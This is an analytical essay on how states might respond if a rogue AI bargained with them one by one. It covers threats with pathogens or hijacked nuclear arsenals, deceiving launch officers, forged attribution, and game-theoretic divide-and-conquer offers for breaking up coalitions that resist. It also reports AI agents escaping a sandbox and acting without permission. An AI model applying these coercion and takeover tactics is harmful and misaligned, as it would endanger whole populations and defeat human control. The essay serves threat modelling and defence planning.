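# Separate Deals or Collective Resistance: How States Might Respond to a Rogue AI

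## The choice facing a threatened state

A rogue AI is an AI system, or a group of them, that pursues its own aims outside human control. If it were able to do grave harm to the world's nearly two hundred governments, it could negotiate with each one separately instead of fighting them all at once. It could offer safety to one and new technology to another, in return for land, electricity, computers or a promise not to interfere. Each government would then have to choose between making its own deal and joining the others in resistance.

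No AI has yet put a government in that position, but the possibility is less remote than it was. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, after testers disabled their cyber safeguards, two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated network without human help in every completed run. AISI also disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had persistently acted against real people and organisations without permission. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it.

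Military planners have little guidance on this choice. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory call a powerful rogue AI a new class of threat actor and a blind spot in existing doctrine, which assumes a human opponent.

### Shulman's argument

In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* in June 2023, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, described how states might settle with a rogue AI one by one. His scenario concerns an AI that reveals its intentions early. An AI that stayed hidden until people had built it an automated industry and army would not need to bargain, since it could stop taking orders. One that moves sooner has great intellectual resources but not much else, and it runs on large server farms, which governments can find and destroy.

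To survive that phase, the AI needs a threat grave enough to make governments hesitate. Shulman suggests a biological weapon, because it depends less on heavy equipment than any other weapon of mass destruction. Creating a pathogen is mostly a design problem and doesn't require anything like the uranium mines and centrifuges needed for a nuclear bomb. The Soviet bioweapons programme employed about 50,000 people and achieved little with the technology of its day, but Shulman expects far more from an AI that surpasses the best human biologists. An AI that could kill most people in the world would be able to threaten the superpowers as they threaten each other. A president who wanted to bomb its servers would have to weigh the probable death of most of the country's citizens.

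This premise is still a forecast. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues saw early signs that small groups could use AI to work towards a pandemic pathogen, but judged that AI did not yet seem to let such groups threaten a society's survival. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking its model to help enhance pathogens or toxins. Both sources concern people misusing AI, so they provide little evidence about an AI acting for itself.

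Patel doubted that the threat would work even if the AI could carry it out. He suggested that a government would surely rather lose most of its population than lose all power to a machine whose final aim is plainly takeover. Shulman answered that the government would instead be choosing between certain death now and a future in which it might catch up with the AI or the AI's promises might turn out to be true. He claimed that the threat would deter many of the countermeasures governments might otherwise take, but not that it alone would give the AI control of the world.

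If a rogue AI threatens to kill everyone, all states have the same reasons to yield or fight. They have a reason to make separate deals when the AI can choose whom to spare. Shulman imagines it releasing a pathogen that kills after a delay, having already developed a countermeasure. Everyone could then see that those who surrendered lived and those who refused died. Whole states might submit, and so might people whose governments had not.

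Shulman pairs the threat with an inducement. Countries behind in AI might give a great deal for the most advanced systems, and an escaped AI can offer them one because it is such a system itself. His examples of these countries are North Korea, China and Russia, in a world where the United States and its allies lead. The AI would provide technology in exchange for workers, robots and server farms under its own control. The country could check the benefits of some of this technology at once, which matters because it has every reason to distrust the AI.

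The last premise is that a government does not stop the deal by refusing it. The leading powers may press ahead, or another government may accept, leaving the one that refused weaker than before and still under threat. Shulman adds that an AI that makes its allies stronger needs fewer of them. With better targeting, cyberattacks on their enemies and fast industrial growth, the first states to join could soon become too dangerous to attack.

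Patel found it hard to believe that any government would be stupid enough to think that helping an AI build robot armies was sound strategy. He could imagine the AI posing as a criminal gang that wanted to rent servers, but he hoped that even China or Russia would refuse an open bargain. Shulman conceded that one might hope so, but he listed ways the AI could persuade or pressure governments. It could argue that it never chose the officials it was supposed to obey and bore humanity no ill will. It could offer whoever helped it better treatment afterwards while giving up little itself. It would negotiate better than the best human politicians, and it could threaten leaders personally. He also cited the conquistadors, whose local allies did most of the fighting against the Aztec empire.

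The best answer to the objection is that other governments may accept. Patel's question assumes that one government's answer determines whether the AI gets its robot army. If it does, accepting is foolish. But if the AI will get its army somewhere anyway, a government may accept with a clear understanding of the danger, even though the governments are acting foolishly as a group. The AI's superhuman salesmanship is a weaker answer, as Shulman himself told Patel that people resist persuasion a good deal and that no single tool on his list was magic. He put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day, but that estimate covers every route, including those in which the AI never bargains with anyone.

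### Four ways it could end

Threatened states can refuse the AI's demands or accept them, and they can do either together or separately. In collective resistance, they refuse jointly and share the effort of opposing the AI. In a joint settlement, all the threatened states make one bargain with the AI. In a separate deal, one state bargains with the AI without the others' consent. States may also resist alone, each refusing without pooling its effort with others. A real crisis could easily mix these responses, with some governments settling while others fight.

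A state that resists alone may still be able to act forcefully. Vermeer, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, examined three ways to counter a rogue AI that had spread around the world: a high-altitude nuclear burst, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialised AI tools sent against the rogue. He chose options that the United States could in theory carry out by itself, at short notice and with global reach. Other countries would therefore suffer some of the harm whether or not they had agreed. Economists call such an effect on others an externality. Separate deals have one too, because a state that gives the AI a server farm makes it more dangerous to other states.

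The closest thing to a rehearsal of this choice offers weak evidence for collective resistance. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which officials, former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a large cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading worldwide. They said that an attack by a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They also saw that this was incompatible with mobilising and pre-empting China around Taiwan, the response they favoured if China was the attacker. A government that initially blames the wrong party might therefore lose its chance of a coalition.

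The AI in those exercises never communicated, however, so the players had no threat to avert through concessions and no offer to accept. All the players were also on the American side. Their wish to work with China is evidence of what one government might want before bargaining begins.

### One threat, two different games

Some formal models leave out bargaining among states. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a single "human" who chooses whether to trust or pre-empt an AI, which chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Once the AI has at least as much to gain from fighting as from cooperating, conflict is the only equilibrium, the only pair of choices that neither side would want to change on its own. This may fairly represent humanity's interests as a whole, but to show one state making a deal for its own safety while another fights,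 a model needs two states.

Suppose states A and B each choose either to resist the AI or to make a deal with it. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B resists | B deals |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | 3, 3 | 0, x |
| **A deals** | x, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both states resist, they beat the AI but suffer some losses, and each gets a payoff of 3. A state that resists alone gets 0. If both deal, each survives on the AI's terms and gets 1. The rest of the analysis depends on x, the payoff to a state that deals while the other resists.

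Suppose x is 4, because a state that deals while its neighbour resists escapes the attack, receives the technology and leaves the neighbour to fight alone. A now does better by dealing whether B resists (4 against 3) or deals (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both deal and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had resisted. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects each gain by informing on the other, whatever the other does.

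Now suppose x is 2, perhaps because the AI's promises are doubtful or its gifts disappointing. If B resists, A does better to resist too (3 against 2). If B deals, A does better to deal (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but who will each chase a hare if they doubt the others will stay. Joint resistance and joint surrender are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each state expects the other to do.

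Let p be the probability A assigns to B resisting. Resisting is worth 3p to A, and dealing is worth xp + (1 − p), so A should resist when p is greater than 1/(4 − x). If x is 2, A must think B is more likely than not to resist. If x is 2.5, the probability must be above two-thirds. If x is 3, even certainty that B will resist doesn't make resisting strictly better for A, and above 3 the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

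Threats work differently from inducements. Suppose x stays at 2 but the AI lowers the value of lone resistance from 0 to −2. The trust A needs rises from one half to three-quarters, but the game is still a stag hunt, and two states that were sure of each other's resistance would still resist. The exception is a threat that the AI could carry out even against both states resisting together. If joint resistance were worth only 0.5, both states would prefer joint surrender, and there would be no dilemma between them. They would only have to discuss the terms, and would have good reason to do so with the AI together. Patel's first exchange with Shulman, about mass death and loss of power, is a dispute over the value of joint resistance.

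Shulman used the phrase "prisoner's dilemma" for the arms race among great powers that might let an AI get loose. His bargaining scenario fits either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A lagging power that the AI can make rich looks like a player in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that would accept the AI's offer only because it expects its neighbours to accept is in a stag hunt.

Stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas call for different remedies. In a stag hunt, governments need reassurance, such as open lines of communication, visibly committed troops or engineers, and early public refusals to deal. Reassurance fails in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that is certain its partners will fight has the most to gain from letting them fight alone. Somebody has to change the payoffs by punishing states that deal or rewarding those that hold out. The distinction also affects how to interpret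 history. A state that made terms because it had lost faith in its allies was probably in a stag hunt, while one that made terms even though its allies stood firm may well have been in a prisoner's dilemma.

With more than two states, A has to trust that enough of the others will hold out, rather than trusting B alone. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) models American pressure on Denmark over Greenland in this way. In its two-party game, coercion can succeed when nobody outside enforces the rules. With the other NATO members added, cooperation can last if enough of them enforce it, and defection spreads if too few do. Language models played the parts in more than 3,600 simulated games and cooperated more than the theory predicted. In the baseline games played in English, 87 per cent of choices were cooperative where the two-party model had predicted coercion. These simulations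 are thin evidence of how real governments would act with their own countries at stake.

### How an AI differs from a human coercer

All the evidence on this question is by analogy. It comes from human conquerors and blackmailers, wartime alliances, laboratory games, and exercises like RAND's. An AI would differ from any human coercer in ways that could make these analogies misleading.

A rogue AI could bargain with every government at once by running many copies of itself. A human ruler has one foreign ministry and a limited number of trusted envoys, and usually has to deal with targets in some order, which gives the later ones time to watch and prepare. The AI could assign each government a negotiator who spoke its language, and that government would have no way of knowing what its neighbors were being told.

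Shulman expects an AI with strong hacking skills to also have a great deal of private information about the people it negotiates with. That could include how little a government would settle for and how much it really trusts its allies, which is p in the terms above. Human coercers have mostly had to guess at such things, and some of the resistance they met came from guessing wrong.

The choice also depends on what use the AI has for people. Conquerors have usually spared most of a population because, as Patel put it, the population is much of what makes a territory worth having. An AI with robots and automated factories might not have that reason. Shulman thinks it could even accept a mutually destructive war if a few hidden sites held the equipment to rebuild industry from scratch, since it might care little about losing individual copies of itself. Generous and colleagues likewise warn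 that a rogue AI may be impossible to deter or threaten. Such an AI might also break its promises once it no longer needed its partners. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects commitment problems to be especially likely between AIs and humans. These are cases where bargains fail because nothing binds a side that will later gain by breaking them.

A rogue AI also has disadvantages compared with a human coercer. A human coercer normally starts with a country and an army, while a rogue AI that has to bargain starts with neither. Shulman notes that equipment able to rebuild industry would have to be enormous if built with present technology, or else far more advanced than anything that now exists. Until the AI has such equipment, its chips, its power supply and the people who maintain them are all on some government's territory.

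## How an AI could threaten one country with another's weapons

A rogue AI might not need to design its own weapon, as the one in Shulman's scenario does. Governments have already built the means to destroy one another, and an AI that gained the use of one country's weapons could threaten another country with them.

A hostage arsenal is a set of weapons that country A built, that the AI controls or can trigger, and that can reach country B. Nuclear missiles are the most serious example, but armed drones or cyberweapons could also serve. The AI could trigger weapons it doesn't control by deceiving A's commanders into firing them.

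If an AI takes control of A's arsenal, A still owns the weapons, may know how to disable them, and would suffer B's retaliation. If the AI had made its own pathogen instead, A would be one more victim with nothing special to contribute. The situation also differs from a war in which A's government uses AI as a tool. In that case, the government decides whether to start or stop an attack, so B can deter it by threatening A. If a rogue AI controls the weapons, B can still destroy A's cities, but the AI may not care enough about them to be deterred.

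An arsenal's exposure to a rogue AI depends partly on how much of the launch decision a government automates. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to help it retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. China, France, Britain and the United States have since committed to keeping people in charge of launches, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear threats. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automation might still appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Keeping a human officer in the launch process protects better against an AI seizing the weapons than against an AI deceiving the officer, who may willingly give the order if convinced that missiles are on their way.

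### Whose attack is it?

Generous and colleagues point out that an aggressor holds back only if it thinks it might get caught. Because of launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics, nobody could expect to attack the United States with nuclear weapons and get away with it. The researchers worry that AI will lead to weapons that are very hard to trace. A hostage arsenal creates the opposite problem. If a missile from A's territory lands in B, B can trace it, but only as far as A.

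*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which deals with cyber operations that an AI initiates, separates three findings: whose system carried out the operation, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Establishing one does not establish the others. Even finding whose system it was requires showing that a state had effective control of it, using evidence such as code fingerprints and the origin of the infrastructure. If an AI took over A's weapons, all the physical evidence could point to A even though A had lost control of them. The records that would clear A are in A's own command system, which B can't inspect and the AI may have corrupted.

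B will also hesitate to believe A if A truthfully blames a rogue AI for the attack, because a government that had attacked on purpose would have every reason to make the same claim.

The AI could settle part of the question of who controls A's weapons by announcing itself, and it would have to do so to demand payment. It also has a reason to make its threat explicit, since *Out of the Loop Again* found that both elites and the public judge explicit nuclear threats more credible than ambiguous ones. But B would still have to rule out a bluff, human extortionists, or A itself posing as an AI. The AI would probably have to demonstrate its control to prove it, and A might notice and start cutting the AI off. The AI must therefore convince B without alerting A, or control the weapons so firmly that A couldn't cut it off even if it knew.

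### Disarm, strike or pay

If A learns what has happened, it can try to disable the weapons before the AI uses them. That would end the threat to B, but A would also lose whatever protection the weapons gave it. Its rivals, perhaps including B, would know it was exposed until it rebuilt or secured its forces. A would risk less if it had a second force the AI had not reached, such as submarines at sea, though that force may also become less safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect AI-based intelligence to make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to locate, which would make a disarming strike more feasible.

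In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) described a similar trap, in which two governments have both gone on high alert after an accident. While both stay on alert, each deters the other, but whichever stands down first gives the other a good chance to attack. He thought they should work out beforehand how to stand down together, with each temporarily admitting observers it would normally refuse. A hostage arsenal makes such an exchange harder to balance, since only A needs to disarm. B would have to stand down some of its own forces or guarantee A's safety in the meantime.

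If A does nothing, or B can't tell whether A has acted, B may consider striking A's weapons first. Schelling insisted that "accidents do not cause war" and that decisions do. On his account, a government rushes into war after an accident or a false alarm because it sees an enormous advantage in striking first and assumes its enemy sees the same.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strongly B could be tempted to strike first. Let the harm to B from a full attack by A's arsenal be 1. Let q be the probability B assigns to that attack if it waits, d the share of the weapons that B's first strike would destroy, and k the other harm that the strike would bring on B, such as fallout or war with A's allies. Assume that the AI fires whatever weapons survive the strike. B's expected harm is then q if it waits and 1 − d + k if it strikes, so striking is less harmful to B when q is greater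 than 1 − d + k. If d is 0.8 and k is 0.1, the threshold for q is 0.3. If better intelligence raises d to 0.95, the threshold falls to 0.15.

Schelling's remedy was to make retaliatory forces hard to destroy. A government that can retaliate later has time to wait for better evidence, and its enemy, knowing this, is also less likely to attack in haste. This works because A's leaders' fear of retaliation keeps q low. If the AI decides whether to fire A's missiles, B's submarines may not deter an attack even if they would survive it. But a blackmailing AI has a different reason to hold back, since it has less to bargain with after it fires.

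B's remaining option is to pay the AI. Suppose B puts q at 0.4. With the first set of numbers, its best choice without a deal is then to strike, for an expected loss of 0.3. If the AI offers to cut the risk to 0.05 and B trusts the offer, B should be willing to pay up to 0.25. A would also pay, because B's strike would land on its territory, and it might pay more to keep its loss of control secret from other rivals. The AI could collect from both governments for leaving A's missiles in their silos. It could then offer B the missiles' locations to make A pay more.

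When either government makes a separate deal with the AI, it harms the other. Whatever B hands over strengthens the AI against A, and if A gives the AI something to keep quiet, B can't judge its own danger. The two governments could do better by cooperating. A would disable its arsenal, B would promise not to take advantage, and the AI would have no protection left to offer. But A would be relying on B's promise when B could break it with the least risk.

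### From catalytic war to blackmail

Strategists in the early nuclear age worried about a related danger they called catalytic war, in which a third party sets off a war between two other states. The name comes from the chemical catalyst, which starts a reaction and comes out unchanged. Strategists usually imagined the third party as a small or new nuclear power that wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy each other. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, counted catalytic war among the ways a nuclear war might begin. His essay on the hazards of the arms race appeared in *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal Daedalus. Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* (1962) was an academic article devoted to the idea.

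Novelists came closer to describing a hostage arsenal. Schelling complained that they had been more explicit in print than analysts about how an accidental war might start, and he particularly admired Peter Bryant's thriller *Red Alert*. In it, an American general who thinks war with Russia is inevitable tries to commit his country to it, using the bombers under his command. Washington and Moscow bargain at the last minute over an attack that the American government never ordered. If an AI that wanted payment controlled the bombers instead, they would be a hostage arsenal.

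No catalytic nuclear war ever happened, and many strategists came to regard the idea as unworkable. Johnson (2021) revived it in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, arguing that a third party no longer needs its own bomb because it can use AI to corrupt the information on which nuclear powers act. His summary of the article for the Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, describes a "double-sided" attack, in which one attacker hits two rival states and convinces each that the other is responsible. Such an attack can work because governments have trouble attributing cyberattacks.

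Johnson gives three fictional scenarios. In one, a group deceives two rivals in this way, and one of them launches a pre-emptive strike that the other sees as unprovoked. In another, false satellite images and other data suggest that a country is moving its mobile nuclear launchers, and its rival attacks. In the third, a faked video shows generals plotting a first strike, and hired hackers leak it into the intended victim's intelligence systems.

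Johnson's real cases are much milder. In 2016 Pakistan's defence minister believed a fabricated report of an Israeli nuclear threat and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry then exposed the report as fiction. The episode is evidence that a minister can fall for a forgery, but his response fell far short of a launch. Johnson accepts that detection tools might expose a deception in time, or that the accused state might reassure its rival through private channels.

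The third parties in these scenarios are people using AI, and they want a war or are willing to risk one. A rogue AI selling protection would want war to remain a threat but not break out. A catalytic attack depends on disguise, but this AI would have to reveal itself, because B can't meet the demands of a blackmailer it doesn't know exists. The same AI could use both methods in turn, first staging an attack that B blames on A, then revealing itself once B has seen how easily it could be drawn into a war.

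Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests such a crisis would be harder to manage, though it barely addresses an AI that bargains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect nuclear powers to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously as their arsenals become easier to destroy, which would make a forged warning more effective. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that the superpowers spent decades developing procedures to manage the risk of nuclear war, but that nothing similar exists for AI more advanced than people.

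The weapons could belong to a country that is not a great power. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study how smaller wars could draw in great powers. They include India and Pakistan among the high-risk cases because each now has a great-power patron opposed to the other's. No Cold War proxy conflict became a war between the superpowers, but they attribute this to constant and sometimes barely successful crisis management, which relied on direct communication and on having hours to decide. They also expect wartime governments to have trouble noticing that an AI has escaped control, attributing its actions to it and intervening. They consider this their most speculative claim, put no numbers on it, and acknowledge that AI-enabled monitoring could make a loss of control easier to see.

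### The owner's duty to warn

Schelling suggested that in the first minutes after an accident, the government concerned should tell its enemy what has happened, make clear that it knows the event was an accident, and ask the enemy not to act until the situation is clearer. Eleven years later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to something similar in a treaty.

The Soviet Union had wanted more. In April 1970 its chief arms negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, asked for measures to keep a third party's provocative attack from leading to war, according to a cable quoted in the notes to Gerard Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970). Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought a later Soviet note almost proposed an alliance against countries that committed provocative acts. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a talk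 in which Kissinger distinguished for the Soviet ambassador between the technical means of notification, which he thought posed no undue problem, and the political implications of acting together. The ambassador replied that Moscow would drop the offending clauses.

The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971), which the two countries signed on 30 September 1971, therefore creates duties to warn but no alliance. Article 2 requires each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. The weapon's owner must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Article 3 requires each country to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems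 or their communications, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Urgent messages go over the hotline between the two capitals.

The interference clause could apply to a rogue AI before any weapon moved, if A noticed the intrusion. A's duty to disable the weapon would help B decide whether to believe A. A government that blames an AI while keeping its missiles ready to fire will seem to be lying, but destroying some of them would make its claim more believable, because a real attacker would want to keep them.

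The agreement does less for the government that has to disarm. It does not forbid B from exploiting A's weakness after A has disabled its weapons. It binds only two countries and covers only nuclear incidents. It also provides no inspectors or penalties, so A could keep quiet and meet the AI's demands instead. The two governments later filled some of the gaps in advance notice of missile tests and other planned launches with the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988), but planned launches are easier to give notice of than unplanned ones.

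B cannot be sure who is sending the warning, either. Since the 1980s, Washington and Moscow have also had Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchange treaty notifications and can carry urgent messages on other subjects. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how their staff test the line with human contact every two hours. This is a sensible check against equipment failure, but the staff would need further proof of who was speaking if an AI could imitate a familiar voice.

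### The Robot Insurgency exercises

Smith and colleagues ran RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with people who might have to handle some of these problems. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first turn, the cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles targeted autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. By the second turn, when players learned that AI agents were responsible, the agents had begun to take over factories. The machines were mostly civilian equipment on American soil, so the United States was in the position of both A and B.

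Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former American officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth run had worked in government, compared with one of the 12 in the third, where nine were junior analysts.

Every group debated who had carried out the attack, because the answer determined whether they wanted to confront China or work with it against a rogue AI. They also considered terrorism, which they thought might call for a broad coalition, preferably one that included China.

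The wish to cooperate with China came up in all four runs, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one group. Its strength is harder to judge, because RAND's analysts drew their findings from notes of the discussions and don't report how many players would have recommended cooperation to a president. A briefing at the start of the second turn also confirmed to players that AI agents were to blame, whereas a government facing a hostage arsenal might never get that confirmation.

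The first turn, when players did not know who was responsible for the attacks, is closer to B's situation. Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action was disruptive. This resembles the temptation to strike first, although the players had nothing at stake. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening military communications, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. A government that has such steps ready can do something useful while it waits for evidence.

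The players also showed some of A's fears. They worried that China or other states would take advantage while the United States was dealing with the attack, and they asked for ways to deter them. Officials with that worry would be slow to switch off their own weapons. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercises provide no evidence on whether it would have believed an American account of a rogue AI or agreed to help. Chinese officials might well have suspected that the AI was an American weapon, particularly if it had come from an American company.

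Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, so the two governments could coordinate against a rogue AI. In one run, players asked for a trusted system separate from existing lines, because the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications by the time they needed to call anyone.

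## Divide-and-conquer offers

An AI with a hostage arsenal can collect from two governments at once. If it faces many governments, it can also make a divide-and-conquer offer, a set of unequal terms chosen so that each government accepts because it expects others to accept. Economists learned how these offers succeed by studying contracts in which a company pays its customers not to buy from a competitor.

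### Paying customers to shut out a rival

From the 1950s, lawyers and economists of the Chicago School argued that no company would find such payments worthwhile. Monopoly prices cost customers more than the monopoly gains, because they prevent some purchases that would have benefited both sides. A customer who gives up the chance to buy from a cheaper seller would therefore want more than the monopoly could afford to pay.

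Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, pointed out that a new competitor may need a minimum number of customers to cover its costs. If there are 100 customers and the competitor needs 15, the monopoly can keep it out by signing only 86 to exclusive contracts. The customers are in a stag hunt. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, because the competitor will stay away regardless, so a tiny payment is enough. If the customers all expect refusals, they all refuse and the competitor enters.

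Rasmusen and colleagues thought exclusion was unlikely where customers could easily talk to one another. But a seller can make talking difficult by demanding an immediate answer. The offer itself may also make customers pessimistic, because they may reason that the seller wouldn't pay for signatures unless it expected to get enough of them.

In 2000 the economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected part of this analysis and described a method that works even if the customers trust one another. The seller fully compensates just enough customers to keep the competitor out and charges everyone monopoly prices. In a reply, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) accepted the correction and stressed that exclusion is profitable only under limited conditions. One condition is that a competitor can't survive on a small scale. For threatened states, the equivalent condition is that resistance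 needs a coalition of some minimum size.

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, had already built a general model that covers exclusive dealing, company takeovers and even the sale of a nuclear weapon to one of several competing nations. A principal makes offers to several agents, and each agent's welfare depends on the deals the others make. The principal must leave each agent at least as well off as that agent would be if it refused. The principal therefore benefits from any deal that makes refusal worse for the remaining agents, even if the deal does more harm than good overall. Each separate deal a rogue AI makes with a state reduces what it must offer the other states to cooperate.

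### Three states and one AI

In a hypothetical example, states A, B and C each gain 9 if resistance to a rogue AI succeeds and 0 if it fails. A state that takes the AI's payment gives up its share of any victory.

If resistance needs all three states, the AI can offer A slightly more than 9, and B and C slightly more than 0 each. A can get at most 9 by refusing, so it accepts regardless of what the others do. B and C can see that A will accept and that they can't win without A. They would get 0 by refusing, so they accept their small offers too. The AI gives up about 9 in total to prevent a victory worth 27 to the three states.

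The AI might have won over all three states by offering each only 1, for a total of 3, but only if each state feared that the others would accept. States that trusted one another would have refused and got 9 each. By offering about 6 more in total, the AI wins them over whether or not they trust one another. In the two-state game described earlier, the AI would likewise need to raise x, the payoff to a state that deals while the other resists, above 3 for only one state. The other would then deal too, rather than resist alone.

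If two states are enough for resistance to succeed, the AI has to win over two of the three. It offers A and B slightly more than 9 each, and C slightly more than 0. A accepts for the same reason as before. B knows that A will accept, but B and C could still resist successfully together, so B won't settle for less than 9 either. Once A and B have accepted, C takes its small offer. The three offers total about 18.

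Now suppose the AI makes its offers to A, then B, then C, and everyone sees each answer. Two states are still enough to win. A state that refuses gets no second offer. We can solve this game by working backwards from what would happen if A refused.

If A refuses, the AI needs both B and C to accept. Either of them could make the resistance succeed by joining A, so each would want slightly more than 9. If defeating the resistance is worth more than 18 to the AI, it will pay them both. A would then be alone and get nothing, so A does better to accept almost any payment at the start. Once A has accepted, the AI would respond to a refusal from B by paying C slightly more than 9, so B also accepts a payment of almost nothing. By then resistance has already failed, so C does the same.

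The AI must be willing to spend the 18, though it never does. If defeating the resistance were worth only 12 to it, it would not buy off both B and C after A refused. A could then hold out for 9, after which B and C would still settle for almost nothing. The table gives the total the AI spends if it is willing to pay however much is needed.

| States needed for resistance to succeed | Cost of offers made at once | Cost of offers made in turn |
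|---|---|---|
| Three | about 9 | almost 0 |
| Two | about 18 | almost 0 |
| One | about 27 | about 27 |

The last row shows the tactic's limits. If every state could defeat the AI alone, one state's deal would not weaken the others, and the AI would have to offer each state the full value of the victory it gave up.

With more targets, even a coercer that can't afford the full price may pay almost nothing. In an example by Rasmusen and colleagues, a monopoly needs signatures from 90 of its 100 customers to exclude a competitor, and each customer would lose 14 if the competitor were excluded. Paying 90 customers in full would cost 1,260, but exclusion is worth only 1,000 to the monopoly. Suppose it pays the first 70 in full, at a cost of 980. It then needs 20 more signatures, which would cost 280 at the full price, and exclusion would bring it 300 from the 30 customers who haven't yet signed.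 Those 30 can see that the monopoly would pay for the last 20 signatures if it had to, so they sign for nothing. The monopoly can therefore afford exclusion from the start, at 980, and no single customer can prevent it by refusing, so the first 70 sign for nothing too.

The AI could also make each payment depend on what the other states do. Suppose it promises each state 10 for accepting, but only a token sum if both of the others also accept. If at least one other state refuses, accepting brings 10 and refusing brings at most 9. If both others accept, accepting brings the token sum and refusing brings nothing. Every state therefore accepts, and the AI pays three token sums. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, describes a theorem by Novikov and Tsvetkov that rewards that depend on the actions of others can induce everyone to accept for arbitrarily small payments,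 without unequal treatment.

Contracts that depend on what other agents do are often impractical in business, where a principal can usually base an agent's terms only on that agent's own actions. An AI negotiating with every government at once could easily draft them. For the contracts to work, the governments would have to believe that the AI would make a payment of 10 that it never intended to make.

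### Sparing a state instead of paying it

A coercer with a weapon does not need to offer payments. Suppose the AI can strike one state, once, and cause it a loss of 10 whether or not resistance succeeds. It announces that it will strike A if A refuses, B if A accepts and B refuses, and C if A and B both accept and C refuses.

If A refuses, its best possible outcome is a victory worth 9 and a loss of 10, for a net of -1. If it accepts, it gets 0, so it accepts. B can predict this and infer that the weapon is now aimed at B, so it accepts too, and then C does. The AI defeats all three states with one weapon that it never fires, and this would work even if any one of them could have won the war alone.

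This works because the AI announces an order. Suppose it said only that it would strike one of the states that refused, chosen at random. If all three refused, each would have a one-in-three chance of being hit, so its expected loss would be about 3.3, compared with a gain of 9. States that trusted one another could hold out.

An exemption is a coercer's promise to spare one target while it goes on threatening the rest. Human coercers have sold exemptions for money and obedience, and the AI could offer them even more freely than payments, since sparing a state uses none of its resources. The AI has to carry out a threat only if the threat fails. If state A refuses, the AI has to use its only weapon and then can't threaten states B and C, which may still be able to win. A government that understood this might doubt that the AI would fire, though it would find the threat easier to believe if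 the AI had many weapons.

### Whom to approach first

The states in these examples are identical, but the AI still treats them differently. Economists have found the same pattern in bonuses for workers who depend on one another. Winter showed that an employer who can't rely on trust among the workers should pay the first enough to make effort worthwhile even if nobody else works, and each later one only enough to make it worthwhile if the earlier ones work. When the states differ, the AI also has to decide which one should get the best offer.

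*Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) solved this problem for a large class of cases. The principal ranks the agents and designs the offers so that accepting is the first agent's best choice whatever the others do, the second agent's best choice if the first accepts, and so on down the list. When the agents' actions affect a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who don't contribute to it, the ranking starts with the agent who values the good least, regardless of how much that agent could contribute.

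Suppose A, B and C value victory at 3, 9 and 15, and resistance needs all three. The AI should make its large offer to A, because it can then win over all three states for about 3 in total, even though their joint loss is 27. If two states are enough to resist, it has to offer A and B about 12 between them. A small offer can therefore break a coalition that relies on a member that cares little about the outcome, however strongly the others feel.

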